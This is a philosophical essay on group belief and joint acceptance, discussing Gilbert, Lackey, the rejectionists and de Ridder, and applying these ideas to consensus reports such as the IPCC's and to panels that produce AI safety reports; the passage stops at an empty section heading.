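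Tuomela includes authority in his definition of group belief. He distinguishes the "operative" members, who have the authority to settle the group's view, from the other members. Under the definition, which Shokri quotes in full, the operative members must jointly accept the claim while doing their jobs and exercising the group's system of authority, and as a result they ought to go on accepting it. They must also mutually believe that they have done this. The other members, if adequately informed, must tend to go along with the claim tacitly, or at least be obliged to do so as members. Finally, there must be a mutual belief in the group that this is so.

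IBM's finance committee might settle the figures and the board might adopt them. The assembly worker hasn't failed in any duty if nobody has told him about them. If he has heard the figures and represents the company at a trade fair, he shouldn't contradict them by telling visitors that profits are up, though he can think whatever he likes about the accounts. Gilbert would need a separate convention or authorisation to explain why the board's view binds the worker, whereas Tuomela needs only the rules that gave the board its authority.

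Tuomela's definition depends on being able to tell which groups have operative members. *Group Belief: Summativism in Non-summativist Cases* questions his contrast between a structured group, such as the government of Finland, and a loose one, such as the Finns, because the number of people in each keeps changing and statisticians can count the Finns. But the distinction can rest on authority instead of numbers. A minister's office lets her settle the government's position on a tax, while no office lets anyone settle what the Finns think. Tuomela has a separate category for loose groups, shared we-beliefs: each member believes the claim and it is common knowledge that they do, much as in the stronger summative account.

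Tuomela also accepts that a group's official view may be one that none of its members holds. His example is a communist party that officially believes capitalist countries will soon perish, although no one in it personally believes this. He says the party has the belief but calls it "spurious". Shokri objects that a spurious belief is a contradiction, because nobody can take a claim to be true while thinking it false. On Shokri's view, the members are only pretending, and Tuomela's definition can't distinguish a group that pretends from one that believes.

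### Is it just loose talk?

Summativists can use this concession to argue that if the party's belief is spurious, the party doesn't believe the claim, and anyone who says it does is speaking loosely. *Group Belief: Defending a Minimal Version of Summativism* gives this reply to cases in which a group adopts a view that none of its members holds, saying that the group has accepted the view but doesn't believe it. Shokri reports that Lackey similarly calls the result of a compromise the group's "official position" or its verdict. On this view, Roz and Mark have an official position on defensive war, even though Roz stated it to keep the peace.

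This reply doesn't help with the two committees, where everyone believes the claim and the phone committee still has no view. Some summativists therefore now say only that shared belief is necessary for group belief, and add a further condition. Lackey's account requires that a significant percentage of the operative members believe the claim, and that their reasons for believing it fit together. Suppose half of a jury thinks the defendant is innocent because he was abroad, and the other half because he was at home all evening. All twelve believe he is innocent, but if they have no other reasons, Lackey would presumably deny that the jury believes it. Shokri thinks this requirement is too strong, because we often attribute beliefs to people without knowing their reasons.

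Shokri also thinks that Lackey makes group belief too rare, and that friends who compromise on a campsite do believe, as a group, that it is the best place to go. He proposes that for a group to believe a claim, most members must believe it "given" considerations that come from the group, and must be mutually aware of this. Each friend may think that Banff isn't the best campsite but that it is, given what the others will accept. That seems true of most campers who compromise. But Shokri has shown only that the friends share the belief that Banff is the best site they can all agree on, which is different from believing that it is the best place to camp.

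Townsend traces much of the disagreement to a difference in method. Gilbert starts from what people ordinarily say, and treats "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable" as a sentence that a theory of group belief has to explain. Her critics start from a theory of belief and use it to judge whether the sentence is true. Some of them, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, accept her description of what Roz and Mark have done but deny that it amounts to belief.

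## Whether a jointly adopted view is belief or acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen was a forerunner of the critics whom Gilbert calls rejectionists. He took belief to be a matter of feeling, and pointed out that an organisation has no body chemistry to give it feelings, though it can put a premise into words and decide to work from it. Gilbert and Pilchman report that he concluded that organisations typically accept things rather than believe them. On this view, when the board of a bakery chain assumes that flour prices will rise, the directors may feel sure that they will, but the chain accepts the premise without any such feeling.

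This argument depends on Cohen's definition of belief, which other philosophers have criticised. Tuomela thinks the feelings in that definition amount to little more than the thought that the claim is true. Leslie Stevenson describes people who feel that a dead husband or wife is in the house, and someone can feel this without believing it. Most rejectionists therefore rely little or not at all on feelings, and argue from how belief relates to truth and choice.

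### The rejectionist argument

In outline, they argue like this:

1. Nobody can believe something simply by deciding to, and belief aims at truth.
2. In Gilbert's examples, a group adopts its view by deciding to, and can do so because the view serves some purpose.
3. So the group's view isn't a belief.
4. People do choose what to accept, and can choose it for practical reasons, so the group's view is an acceptance.

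Roz and Mark fit this description well, since Roz agreed only to avoid an argument, regardless of whether defensive wars are justifiable. But even if they have no joint belief, it doesn't follow that they have a joint acceptance, because their attitude might be neither.

K. Brad Wray, who put forward a version of the argument in 2001, held that a group adopts its view as a means to its goals, and that we will misjudge groups if we forget this. Suppose that in spring a charity's trustees adopt the view that donations will fall by a fifth, because it makes for a cautious budget. In autumn a foundation offers grants to charities that expect to grow, and the trustees drop the view. They have learned nothing new about donations, so the change is irrational if the view was a belief. If it was an acceptance, the charity has only changed a working assumption.

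Anthonie Meijers wrote on the subject in 1999 and 2002. Gilbert chose to answer his claim that an acceptance exists only because whoever has it directly willed it.

De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, considers Raul Hakli's 2006 version the most detailed. Hakli distinguishes direct control over an attitude from indirect control, such as making yourself believe that a door is open by opening it and looking. He defines "proper beliefs" as attitudes of this kind that we can't directly choose, and "acceptances" as those we can. Wray needs to show that a group's view serves its goals, but Hakli needs to show only that the group can choose the view, which makes it an acceptance by definition. He doesn't think this makes it worthless, since he has also argued that a group can know something by accepting it.

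### Whose reasons and whose choice?

In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, Gilbert (2002) answered both the claim about truth and the claim about choice. She thinks the rejectionists look at the members when they should look at the group. Roz wanted to avoid an argument, but it doesn't follow that the pair did. Her motive helped cause their joint view, but it wasn't their joint reason for it.

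Townsend quotes the example Gilbert uses to support this. Three allied states are bombing a country, and the alliance believes that the bombing will achieve its goal. Their representatives, Peter, Antoine and Karl, now want the bombing to stop, each for his own country's reasons. Karl asks whether it will really work. Peter answers that, given the people they are up against, it is just as likely to have the opposite effect, and the others eagerly agree. According to Gilbert, the alliance has given up its belief for a reason that bears on whether the belief is true, even though each man had a different motive.

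The example does show that the three have to talk about the bombing and can't just announce that the old view no longer suits them. But what they said about the bombing probably made no difference. If the enemy had been close to surrender, the three would still have wanted to stop, and Karl would probably have found something else to doubt. When one person picks her conclusion first and then looks for arguments, we say she is rationalising.

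Gilbert's argument about choice starts from the rejectionists' claim that whoever has an acceptance must have willed it. Nobody can accept something on another's behalf without special authority, so if a group's view is an acceptance, the group itself must have willed it. Gilbert and Pilchman then describe six strangers in a railway compartment. One says, "Phew! It's far too stuffy in here," and the others murmur that it is. They now have a collective view about the compartment, but before that moment there was no group that could have willed it.

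A rejectionist could reply that a group can come into existence by accepting something, as a club does when its founders adopt its rules. Gilbert and Pilchman also give a case in which the group already exists. A philosophy department has been meeting for hours when one professor says that the meeting has gone on long enough, and others murmur their assent. The department now has a view that it never resolved to have. Earlier in the same meeting, a professor who had studied morale in sports teams said that they needed to believe their department was one of the best in the world, and everyone concurred. That was a resolution, and Gilbert and Pilchman allow that a group can will itself to believe something in this sense.

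Gilbert and Pilchman deny that resolving to believe something together is enough to produce the belief. In one example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe their future is bright. They don't collectively believe it until one of them says, "Our future is indeed bright!", and the other agrees. Hakli replies that "nothing special is required" for this extra step. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that something could prevent it, such as the phone ringing or Trudy having second thoughts. De Ridder sides with Hakli, because a group that takes two steps can still end up with whatever view it likes. That seems right, since somebody who decides to wave to a friend may also be interrupted, but waving is still voluntary.

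Gilbert and Pilchman recognize that if Hakli is right about Fran and Trudy, and they themselves are right about the railway compartment, a group's view is neither belief nor acceptance.

Gilbert also argues that a different phenomenon better fits the name "collective acceptance". She treats supposing something for the sake of argument as a standard case of acceptance, and a seminar that assumes for an hour that nobody has free will has done something different from one that concludes it. But supposing commits people to much less than acceptance in Cohen's sense does. A rejectionist can agree that the second seminar isn't just supposing and still say that it has accepted its conclusion.

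### Should the same standards apply to groups and people?

Gilbert and Pilchman eventually question the method behind these arguments. The rejectionists defined belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, then asked which of the two a group's view resembles. Gilbert and Pilchman prefer Plato's procedure in the *Republic*, where he investigates justice in a city and justice in a person largely on their own terms. They suggest calling the individual's attitude "belief-i" and the group's "belief-c". There would then be no reason to expect a group's view to be either belief-i or acceptance-i, and they think the debate over which it is has reached something of a stalemate.

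Deborah Tollefsen replied to the rejectionists along similar lines in "Rejecting Rejectionism" (2003). De Ridder also credits her with suggesting that involuntariness may be a feature of human belief that groups need not share, but he doesn't find this convincing. We have hardly any evidence about what minds unlike ours could believe at will, and anyone who makes an exception for groups ought to explain why.

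Wray (2003), in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?*, maintained that rejectionism was still viable after Gilbert's criticisms. Wray thought the debate over method revealed the real disagreement, which was that Gilbert and the rejectionists had not agreed on what anyone may assume at the outset. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, lists the dispute between Gilbert and the rejectionists among three continuing disputes about group belief.

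Calling the group's attitude "belief-c" won't help someone who wants to know how far to trust it. When people hear that a committee believes a dam is safe, they assume, as they would with an engineer, that the committee considered the dam's condition and would have said something else if it had found a crack. If belief-c doesn't support those assumptions, somebody needs to warn them.

Kay Mathiesen's work on the epistemic features of group belief deals more directly with this. De Ridder quotes her condition that a "subjectively epistemically rational" group must aim to hold true views and avoid false ones, and must follow practices that it considers effective for that aim. He objects that the condition can't explain what it is for a group to have a view, because it already refers to the group's view of its own practices. He also points out that she doesn't say whether it is a condition for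 group belief or for acceptances that aim at truth. On the second reading, a rejectionist can distinguish a committee that tries to get things right from one that doesn't, while saying that both only accept their conclusions.

Townsend tries to save Gilbert's account by changing what the members commit themselves to. He says a person might decide it would be good for him to believe that his work is going well, and commit himself to having that belief, without yet believing it. Likewise, the directors of a tobacco company might decide it would be good for business if the company believed that smoking doesn't cause cancer. They would then have considered whether the belief is useful without considering whether smoking causes cancer.

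Townsend adopts Pamela Hieronymi's idea that someone forms a belief by settling a question for herself. He proposes that a group's members collectively believe p if and only if they are jointly committed "to p as true". The directors fail this test because they never took up the question about cancer. He suspects that Roz and Mark fail it too, since they weren't trying to settle anything about war. Townsend accepts that his proposal contradicts some of what people ordinarily say about groups. He thinks the bombing alliance passes because the three men discussed the bombing itself rather than the merits of believing in it. That seems generous, since each of them had decided on his answer before Karl raised the question.

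### A company that denies what it knows

Jennifer Lackey also uses a tobacco company to argue that joint commitment is not enough for group belief, in a 2020 paper and again in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). In her slightly fictionalised example, every director of Philip Morris knows of and believes the massive scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and causes disease. Because of the money at stake, they jointly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for one's health. The company prints this in its advertisements.

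The company is plainly lying. Lackey defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending to deceive others about it. But if the directors' agreement means that the company believes smoking is harmless, the advertisements state what the company believes, and it isn't lying. Dunn, in a review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, says that the joint acceptance account makes group belief too voluntary, so groups can escape the charge of lying too easily.

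Lackey rejects the reply that the company first formed the belief that smoking is harmful and then agreed to deny it, because nothing in the story requires this. Each director believes that smoking is harmful, but on Gilbert's account that isn't enough to make it the company's belief. The reply also wouldn't cover her other case, in which BP's executives declare that the chemicals they are spraying on an oil spill are safe. They don't know whether this is true and don't care, because they only want to protect the company's money and reputation. In this case the company has no real belief about the chemicals to conceal.

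In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) accepts the consequence that Lackey finds absurd. He says that Philip Morris, as she describes it, doesn't lie but forms its belief badly, and that this is what we blame it for. The company may have the scientific evidence and ignore it, or its directors may also jointly accept that the studies are unreliable, in which case the company lacks evidence it ought to have. Schwengerer compares this with a physicist who protects his favourite theory by staying away from any talk that might refute it.

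Both failings deserve blame, but a smoker who trusted the advertisements has a different complaint, that the company meant to mislead him. If the company believed smoking was harmless, it can't have meant to mislead him about that. Schwengerer does allow that a group lies when its members agree on one thing and then announce the opposite. But on his view, the directors can prevent the company from lying by agreeing on the false claim before they publish it. This is a serious objection to the joint acceptance account.

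### Members' beliefs and their reasons

Lackey agrees with the rejectionists that joint acceptance isn't belief, but she still thinks groups can have beliefs, because Philip Morris couldn't lie without one. On her account, a group believes what enough of its operative members believe, provided that their grounds aren't "substantively incoherent" when put together. The directors all believe that smoking is harmful, presumably for the same scientific reasons, so the company believes it too and its advertisements are lies.

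On her account, a group can still say things that none of its members believes, because people can authorise a spokesperson to speak, and even lie, for them, though not to believe something for them.

Dunn illustrates the condition about grounds with a hiring example. Everyone in a department thinks the same candidate is the best hire, half because they want the department to thrive and think she is the best teacher and researcher, and half because they want to ruin it and think she is the worst. If a glowing reference arrives, nobody can say whether it supports the department's view or undermines it. The department can't use its view to make plans either, since the two halves want her for opposite purposes. Lackey concludes that the department has no group belief about who is the best hire.

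Dunn worries that this reasoning rules out too much. He imagines a team of security advisers who all think that a foreign country is at little risk of collapse. Some rely mainly on its economy and others mainly on its politics, and both look healthy. Their grounds don't conflict, so on Lackey's account the team believes that the risk is low. But if the economy crashes while the politics stays calm, it is just as hard to say whether the team's view has lost its support. Lackey would have to either tolerate such cases or deny that the team has a belief, and Dunn suspects that denying it would leave very few group beliefs. A similar dispute continues over when a group's belief is justified. Lackey again requires the members' combined grounds to be consistent, and *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* (2023) questions her judgement about the examples she bases this on, in which museum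 guards believe the same thing for different reasons.

Lackey thinks her point about lying counts against every theory on which a group can believe something that none of its members does. Dunn disagrees, and gives the example of a group that votes on the premises of an argument. Three workers must decide whether to take a pay cut to fund new safety equipment. They agree that the cut is worth taking if, and only if, the workplace is dangerous, the equipment would work, and they could bear the loss. The names and votes here are one way of filling in the case:

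| Worker | Is it dangerous? | Would the equipment work? | Could they bear the cut? | Is the cut worth taking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it follows from the premises |

If the group's view follows from the majority's answers on the premises, the group thinks the cut is worth taking, although each worker thinks it isn't. Lackey replies that a group could keep changing its voting rule until it got the answer it wanted. But a group may have its rule written into its charter because its members sincerely think it is the most reliable one. If the rule is fixed and everyone votes honestly, the members can't choose the outcome. So a group can have a view that differs from all its members' views without having chosen it to suit itself.

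### Trusting the procedure

De Ridder uses a similar idea to repair Gilbert's account. On his version, a group believes p if and only if its operative members are jointly committed to believe p as a body, and each of them believes that the procedure they used to form this commitment is reliable, meaning likely to lead to the truth. He considers requiring every operative member to believe p instead, which would deal with the tobacco company, but rejects this because it would abandon Gilbert's claim that a group can believe what its members don't.

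The members needn't have thought about whether the procedure is reliable. It is enough that they would say it is if asked, and have no reason to think otherwise. But they must also trust the procedure on this particular occasion, including the information that went into it. For example, a department may trust its votes in general but distrust one it took after its members had been drinking heavily.

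De Ridder illustrates the account with a philosophy department that wonders whether joining a larger school would protect it from budget cuts. Its members share what they know, correct misunderstandings, and score a table of pros and cons. They accept whichever option comes out as more plausible, and they trust this method because each of them has only some of the relevant information. On this account, the department believes the result, whereas Philip Morris doesn't believe its advertisements, because its directors know that asking what is good for sales is no way to find out whether smoking is harmful.

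Lackey had argued in advance that no link to truth could rescue the joint commitment account. One of her reasons was that people form beliefs in ways that have little to do with truth, such as by wishful thinking. De Ridder's condition allows for this, because members can trust a procedure that is in fact hopeless. Lackey also argued that the standard examples of group belief would fail any such test. For example, a search committee often picks everyone's second choice to avoid conflict. De Ridder replies that whether this committee believes its choice is the best candidate depends on what its members think of their method. The committee believes it if they consider voting a good way to find the best candidate, but not if they voted only because the rules required it.

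A referee suggested a harder case, in which the tobacco directors want to hide the evidence and let an eminent, generally reliable academic settle the company's view, knowing that he has publicly doubted the link between smoking and heart disease. De Ridder says that whether the company believes the result depends on whether the directors trust the academic on this subject. If they think their own evidence is better, they don't consider the procedure reliable here, and the company doesn't believe the result. If they really think he knows better, the company does believe it, and the directors will probably come to believe it too.

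This is also why, on de Ridder's account, groups rarely believe something their members don't. Someone who trusts the procedure has a good reason to believe what it produced. She can still dissent, perhaps because she thinks bad luck made it go wrong this time, but she can't think it was bound to go wrong. De Ridder insists that this doesn't return him to the summative account, on which a group believes something because its members do. He thinks the members usually come to believe it because the group reached it by a method they trust.

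De Ridder thinks his condition also answers Hakli. He argues that the group can't choose to have a belief because its members can't choose to believe that their procedure is reliable. As he states it, this doesn't follow, since a choice can depend on a condition that nobody chose. On a wet day you can choose to walk in the rain, even though you can't choose whether it rains. A better reason is that members who picked the answer they wanted and then followed the procedure for show could hardly think it was likely to find the truth. De Ridder admits that a group may choose a procedure while knowing what it will produce. He compares this to a person who can decide whether to read a book that has turned all his friends into vegetarians, but not whether it will convince him.

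### What would make the group change its view?

Suppose a woman who lives below a dam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe, and then an engineering panel announces that it is. If the panel would say "safe" 95 per cent of the time when a dam is safe and only 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, she should now be almost 99 per cent sure. If the panel would have called the dam safe either way, to protect house prices in the valley, she should stay at 80 per cent.

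Knowing whether a panel's view is a belief or an acceptance doesn't tell a reader whether the panel followed the evidence. Groups can form beliefs by wishful thinking, and they can accept things on evidence. A jury can follow the evidence even when its members privately disagree with the verdict. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know*, each juror believes the defendant is guilty because of hearsay, but the rules don't allow a jury to consider hearsay, and the remaining evidence favours innocence. Some philosophers say that the jury justifiably believes he is innocent, while a rejectionist would say that it accepts this rather than believes it. Either way, a new eyewitness could change the verdict, but more hearsay should not. Someone who knows the rules can learn a good deal from the verdict, though not what the jurors privately think.

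Changes of view are open to the same misunderstanding. If the engineers withdraw their statement two years later, people in the valley will naturally assume that somebody has found a crack. They would be right to worry if an inspection prompted the change, but not if a new sponsor disliked the old wording. Wray warns about groups that seem to change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons, and this case shows why the warning matters in practice. The residents should find out why the panel changed its view before they conclude anything about the dam.

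## Consensus reports: how a panel arrives at one text

To find out why a panel adopted or dropped a view, a reader has to look at how its members produced their text. Usually a government or an academy appoints them. Some of them write a draft, outsiders comment on it, and the members argue about the wording until they are all willing to publish it. They then sign off on the report, which appears with their names at the front.

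A consensus report is the clearest case of joint acceptance among the texts that experts sign. The panel members know who the others are, and each knows that all of them have read the draft and had a chance to object. When the objections stop, the members have openly shown that they will let the text stand as the panel's view. On Margaret Gilbert's account, they are then jointly committed to it.

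None of this requires every member to believe the text. A panel of eight might have to report whether a river is safe to swim in. Seven members think it is, but Priya thinks twelve water samples are too few to tell. She can argue until the others agree with her, or get the sentence changed to "The twelve samples we took were clean." She can ask for a footnote, write a dissenting statement or resign. Or she can decide the point isn't worth another meeting and accept the majority's sentence, in which case the report will read exactly as if the others had convinced her.

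### Approval, adoption and acceptance at the IPCC

What Priya can do in practice depends on the panel's rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has very detailed rules. Its members are countries. Scientists write its reports, but government representatives meet to decide whether a report goes out in the IPCC's name.

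Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2018), as amended up to October 2013, work on a report begins with a meeting to outline it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the officers of an IPCC working group choose the lead authors from these nominees and other experts they know of. They must aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of countries, of men and women, and of people with and without previous IPCC experience. The lead authors write a first draft, and other experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. After a revision, governments and experts review the text together for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered the comments.

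The governments then meet and approve, adopt or accept each text, depending on which part of the report it belongs to. *Approving* a text means discussing it and agreeing on it line by line. *Adopting* it means endorsing it section by section, a page or less at a time. *Accepting* it means declaring, without detailed discussion, that it presents "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter".

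| Text | What the governments do | How closely they go through it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary for Policymakers of a working group's report | The working group approves it, then the whole Panel accepts it | Line by line |
| Full chapters of the same report | The working group accepts them | As a whole |
| Summary of the Synthesis Report, which draws the other reports together | The Panel approves it | Line by line |
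| Longer part of the Synthesis Report | The Panel adopts it | Section by section |
| Technical papers on single topics | They comment on drafts, but don't approve, adopt or accept the result | No collective decision |

The line-by-line work is slow. Governments spend five to seven working days on the Synthesis Report, which has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty pages.

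At the IPCC, governments "accept" a report when they judge it fair and complete, even if they doubt some of its estimates. Philosophers use "acceptance" for different attitudes. The IPCC (2021) explains in a factsheet that acceptance involves no line-by-line discussion between scientists and governments. Working groups must state on the cover of the full report that they have accepted it "but not approved in detail".

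Approval comes much closer to what Gilbert means by joint acceptance, because the delegates openly agree to let each sentence stand. But the delegates represent governments, so a reader can infer less about what climate scientists think from the approval itself than from the authors' part in it. The coordinating lead authors, who each oversee a major section, should be consulted on whether the summary is consistent with the main report, and the lead authors remain responsible for the chapters.

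Wording that diplomats agreed on for the summary can also end up in the chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may correct grammar and make minor edits, but otherwise they should change only what is needed to match the approved summary. They must list such changes in writing, which makes it harder to add one unnoticed.

The names in an IPCC report are also easy to mistake for a list of people who agreed to its text. The final draft should credit lead authors, contributing authors, reviewers and review editors, but contributing authors and reviewers are named without having agreed to what the report says. Lead authors may edit a contributing author's material, merge it with other people's or amend it, and a reviewer may have objected to a chapter's main finding and been overruled.

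### What a dissenter can do at the IPCC

If Priya were a lead author, she could cite rules on recording disagreement. Lead authors must record scientifically or technically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences of opinion remain at the end, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. In a technical paper, differing views from the last round of government comments can go into a footnote.

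The IPCC has a procedure for handling disagreements about errors in its published reports. Someone who thinks they have found an error can report it, and the current officers and the original authors look into it. If they can't agree after two rounds of review by other experts, the IPCC chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that it will stay unresolved until the next reassessment. Nobody may use this procedure just because they would have interpreted the science differently.

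These provisions are generous, but they depend on someone deciding which views are valid. The lead authors decide first, and theirs is the consensus the dissenter is disputing. The review editors are a partial check on them. A better check may be that the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once the report is out, so a patient reader can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

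### The geneticists and the radiation limit

In the mid-1950s, leading American geneticists and officials of the Atomic Energy Commission were making conflicting statements about radiation. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists, among others, to resolve the conflict, and in 1956 the Academy published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*. The geneticists reported a consensus, although they had disagreed among themselves.

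Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied how the panel arrived at one text. Its members had to settle on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a question that was technically hard and socially and politically important. They wanted to agree, but they also saw value in reporting accurately how far they disagreed and about what. In Beatty's account, worries about their credibility, authority and standing as experts affected how they balanced these aims. He describes the agreed position as "jointly accepted", borrowing Gilbert's idea to explain how a group can publish one view without revealing how its members differ.

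Beatty thinks that committees do this often. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, he considers possible justifications. One is the paternalistic idea that hearing one voice is good for the public, just as it is supposedly good for children when parents hide their differences about how to raise them. Another is that the experts want to protect their status as experts, which is harder while they openly contradict one another, but this serves them at least as much as the public.

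A consensus report can hide from the public how far its experts disagree. Suppose three geneticists estimate how many children a certain dose would harm, and their answers are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. All three can sincerely recommend the same limit, since even the one with the lowest estimate thinks caution has few drawbacks. Their report gives the limit and the middle estimate, so it would look the same if their answers had been 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000. But a government that saw the wider spread would have good reason to pay for more research before building anything that exposes people to the dose, whereas with the narrower spread it could save the money.

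So the geneticists could have agreed on the limit without saying anything they thought was false, but a reader who infers that they also agreed on the harm will be badly misled.

### Publishing the disagreement

Four years later, Beatty and Moore (2010) asked in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* whether a panel should be unanimous. They accept that there can be good reasons to doubt the authority of a group of scientists, but deny that a lack of unanimity is one of them. They also think demanding unanimity, or something close to it, harms the scientists' discussions and the openness that gives science its authority in a democracy.

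If ministers ignore any panel with a dissenter on it, the seven members who think the river is safe need Priya's consent. They can get it by weakening the sentence, which gives her more influence than any of them. Or they can appeal to her loyalty, and she keeps quiet. Ministers get a unanimous report either way, and after a few years of this they can learn nothing from unanimity, because they would have seen it whatever the members thought.

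Beatty and Moore think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a discussion is better when it includes a "non-dismissible minority", people whose objections the majority must take seriously. They therefore recommend "deliberative acceptance", a version of Gilbert's joint acceptance in which the consensus is partly about the content and partly about the procedure. On a natural reading, Priya could agree that the panel had discussed the samples properly and let "The river is safe" stand as its conclusion, while the report said that one member in eight still thought the samples too few.

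This resembles de Ridder's repair of Gilbert's account, in which members have to trust the procedure behind their joint view. But de Ridder wanted to explain when a group believes something, while Beatty and Moore want to explain when the public should listen to a group, so it matters less to them whether the result counts as a belief.

The weak point in their proposal is the word "non-dismissible". A company with money at stake may get a friendly doubter appointed to a panel, and would benefit from a report that "two of the twelve members disagreed". The majority can't be the only judge of whether a minority deserves a hearing, and the number of dissenters doesn't settle the question either. Publishing the minority's reasons helps. If Priya writes that all twelve samples came from one dry week in July, any reader can see that she has a point.

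### Sea level and the extremes

Masking matters most when the members disagree about how bad things could get. Shortly after the IPCC released its fourth assessment, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's stress on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then become "anchored" in policymakers' minds. They wanted policymakers to understand "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay" as well. Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum.

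Their main example was the rise in sea level. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the IPCC's figures. In the warmest scenario, the best estimates up to the end of the century were 28 cm from water expanding as it warms, 12 cm from melting glaciers, and minus 3 cm from the ice sheets, because the IPCC assumed that Antarctica would gain more ice than Greenland would lose. This total of 37 cm did not include ice sheets sliding into the sea faster than before, so the IPCC had to add an amount for that. Nobody could yet model this properly, but observations suggested that it had contributed between 0 and 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003, and the projections assumed that this rate would stay constant.

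At a constant rate, faster-flowing ice adds at most 7 cm in a hundred years. If the rate instead climbed steadily from 0.7 to 7 mm a year over the century, it would add about 39 cm and roughly double the total. The tenfold increase is only an illustration and may be far too high. But a mayor who saw only the published range would not know how heavily it depended on the part that nobody could model.

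*On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces an abstract in which Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer asked why a consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet had disintegrated. The IPCC's third assessment had expressed a consensus on how much the sheet's collapse would raise the sea, but that consensus was gone by the fourth, which would have unpleasantly surprised anyone who had relied on it as settled science.

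A letter in reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (January 2008), called several statements in *The Limits of Consensus* misleading. One was the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC's working group on physical science to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level.

The reply is partly convincing. If nobody could model the ice flow, a scientist writing alone would also have had to assume something, so the need to agree may not have produced the cautious number. But she could have added that she saw a one in twenty chance of a much larger rise. That is harder for a panel, whose members may all think an extreme outcome is possible but put the chance anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent. The easiest thing for them to agree on is leaving the figure out.

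Consensus can also err on the high side. Extremes can lie in either direction, so a panel that leaves them out will sometimes omit reasons for calm. Grist, an environmental magazine, read the article as saying that the scientific consensus most likely underestimates future climate impacts, but the abstract says only that consensus "may" leave out extremes.

### The case for a single text

People who defend consensus reports usually argue from the needs of the reader. If twelve experts give twelve opinions to a minister who has to make a decision soon, she will probably pick the one that suits her party, and her opponents will pick another. With a single text, neither side can do this. The IPCC also has governments agree to every line of a summary, so they will find it awkward to call the summary alarmist later.

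Oppenheimer and his colleagues accept part of this. They said that consensus was "no longer as critical" as a full exploration of uncertainty, because the general credibility of climate science was by then established. By that reasoning, a subject whose basic claims many governments still doubt might gain more from a consensus report than climate science did in 2007.

The defence works best for recommendations. A hospital can't follow three radiation limits at once, so a panel asked for a limit has to give one. The defence works less well for estimates, because planners often need the whole range. Suppose a port's sea wall is high enough for the panel's best estimate of sea level rise. Raising the wall by half a metre would cost £2 million, and a flood would cost £100 million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the sea will rise enough to flood the port, the expected loss is £5 million,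 so the port's engineer should raise the wall, but she will leave it at its current height if the panel has told her only its best estimate.

A panel can therefore publish one recommendation under every member's name and report alongside it how far apart the members' estimates were. The IPCC's rule about recording valid minority views shows that a single text can include more than one opinion. Such reports are longer and give opponents more to quote, so a panel may reasonably decide to leave out the differences on some subjects. It should then at least avoid describing its agreement on what to do as agreement about the facts.

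### Reports and papers on AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the Turing Award winners who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union, nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel. The panel resembles the IPCC in this respect but has a much smaller role, advising the chair on the report's content. According to the report's opening pages, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach".

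The panel members were thus more like IPCC reviewers than like the governments that approve a summary. An adviser from Kenya or Japan commented on the text, but nothing in the description suggests that she had to consent to it. If Bengio and the writers considered her objection and kept the sentence, her name would still be listed. A headline such as "Thirty countries agree on the dangers of AI" would therefore be wrong, because the countries nominated advisers and the advisers gave feedback, and neither amounts to agreeing to the text.

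Under this arrangement, the writers don't have to negotiate each line with more than 30 delegations, so they can be blunter and can keep a finding that one government dislikes. But the report lacks the government support that IPCC summaries have. A government that nominated an adviser can reject the findings without contradicting anything it agreed to.

Bengio also leads the United Nations' group of experts on AI, according to TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów*, a Polish news report from the autumn of 2026. The group has 40 members, and a reader of its reports should ask which of these models it follows. Suppose all 40 had to agree to every sentence, and each would object to a given sentence only one time in fifty, independently of the others. A sentence would then have about a 45 per cent chance of being accepted by everyone, so more than half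 of the first draft's sentences would have to be cut or changed. The remaining text would contain little on subjects where the members differ, although they would all agree with it. If a smaller group wrote the text and the rest only commented, it could include more on those subjects, but the 40 names would be weaker evidence of agreement.

### Twenty-two authors and one "we"

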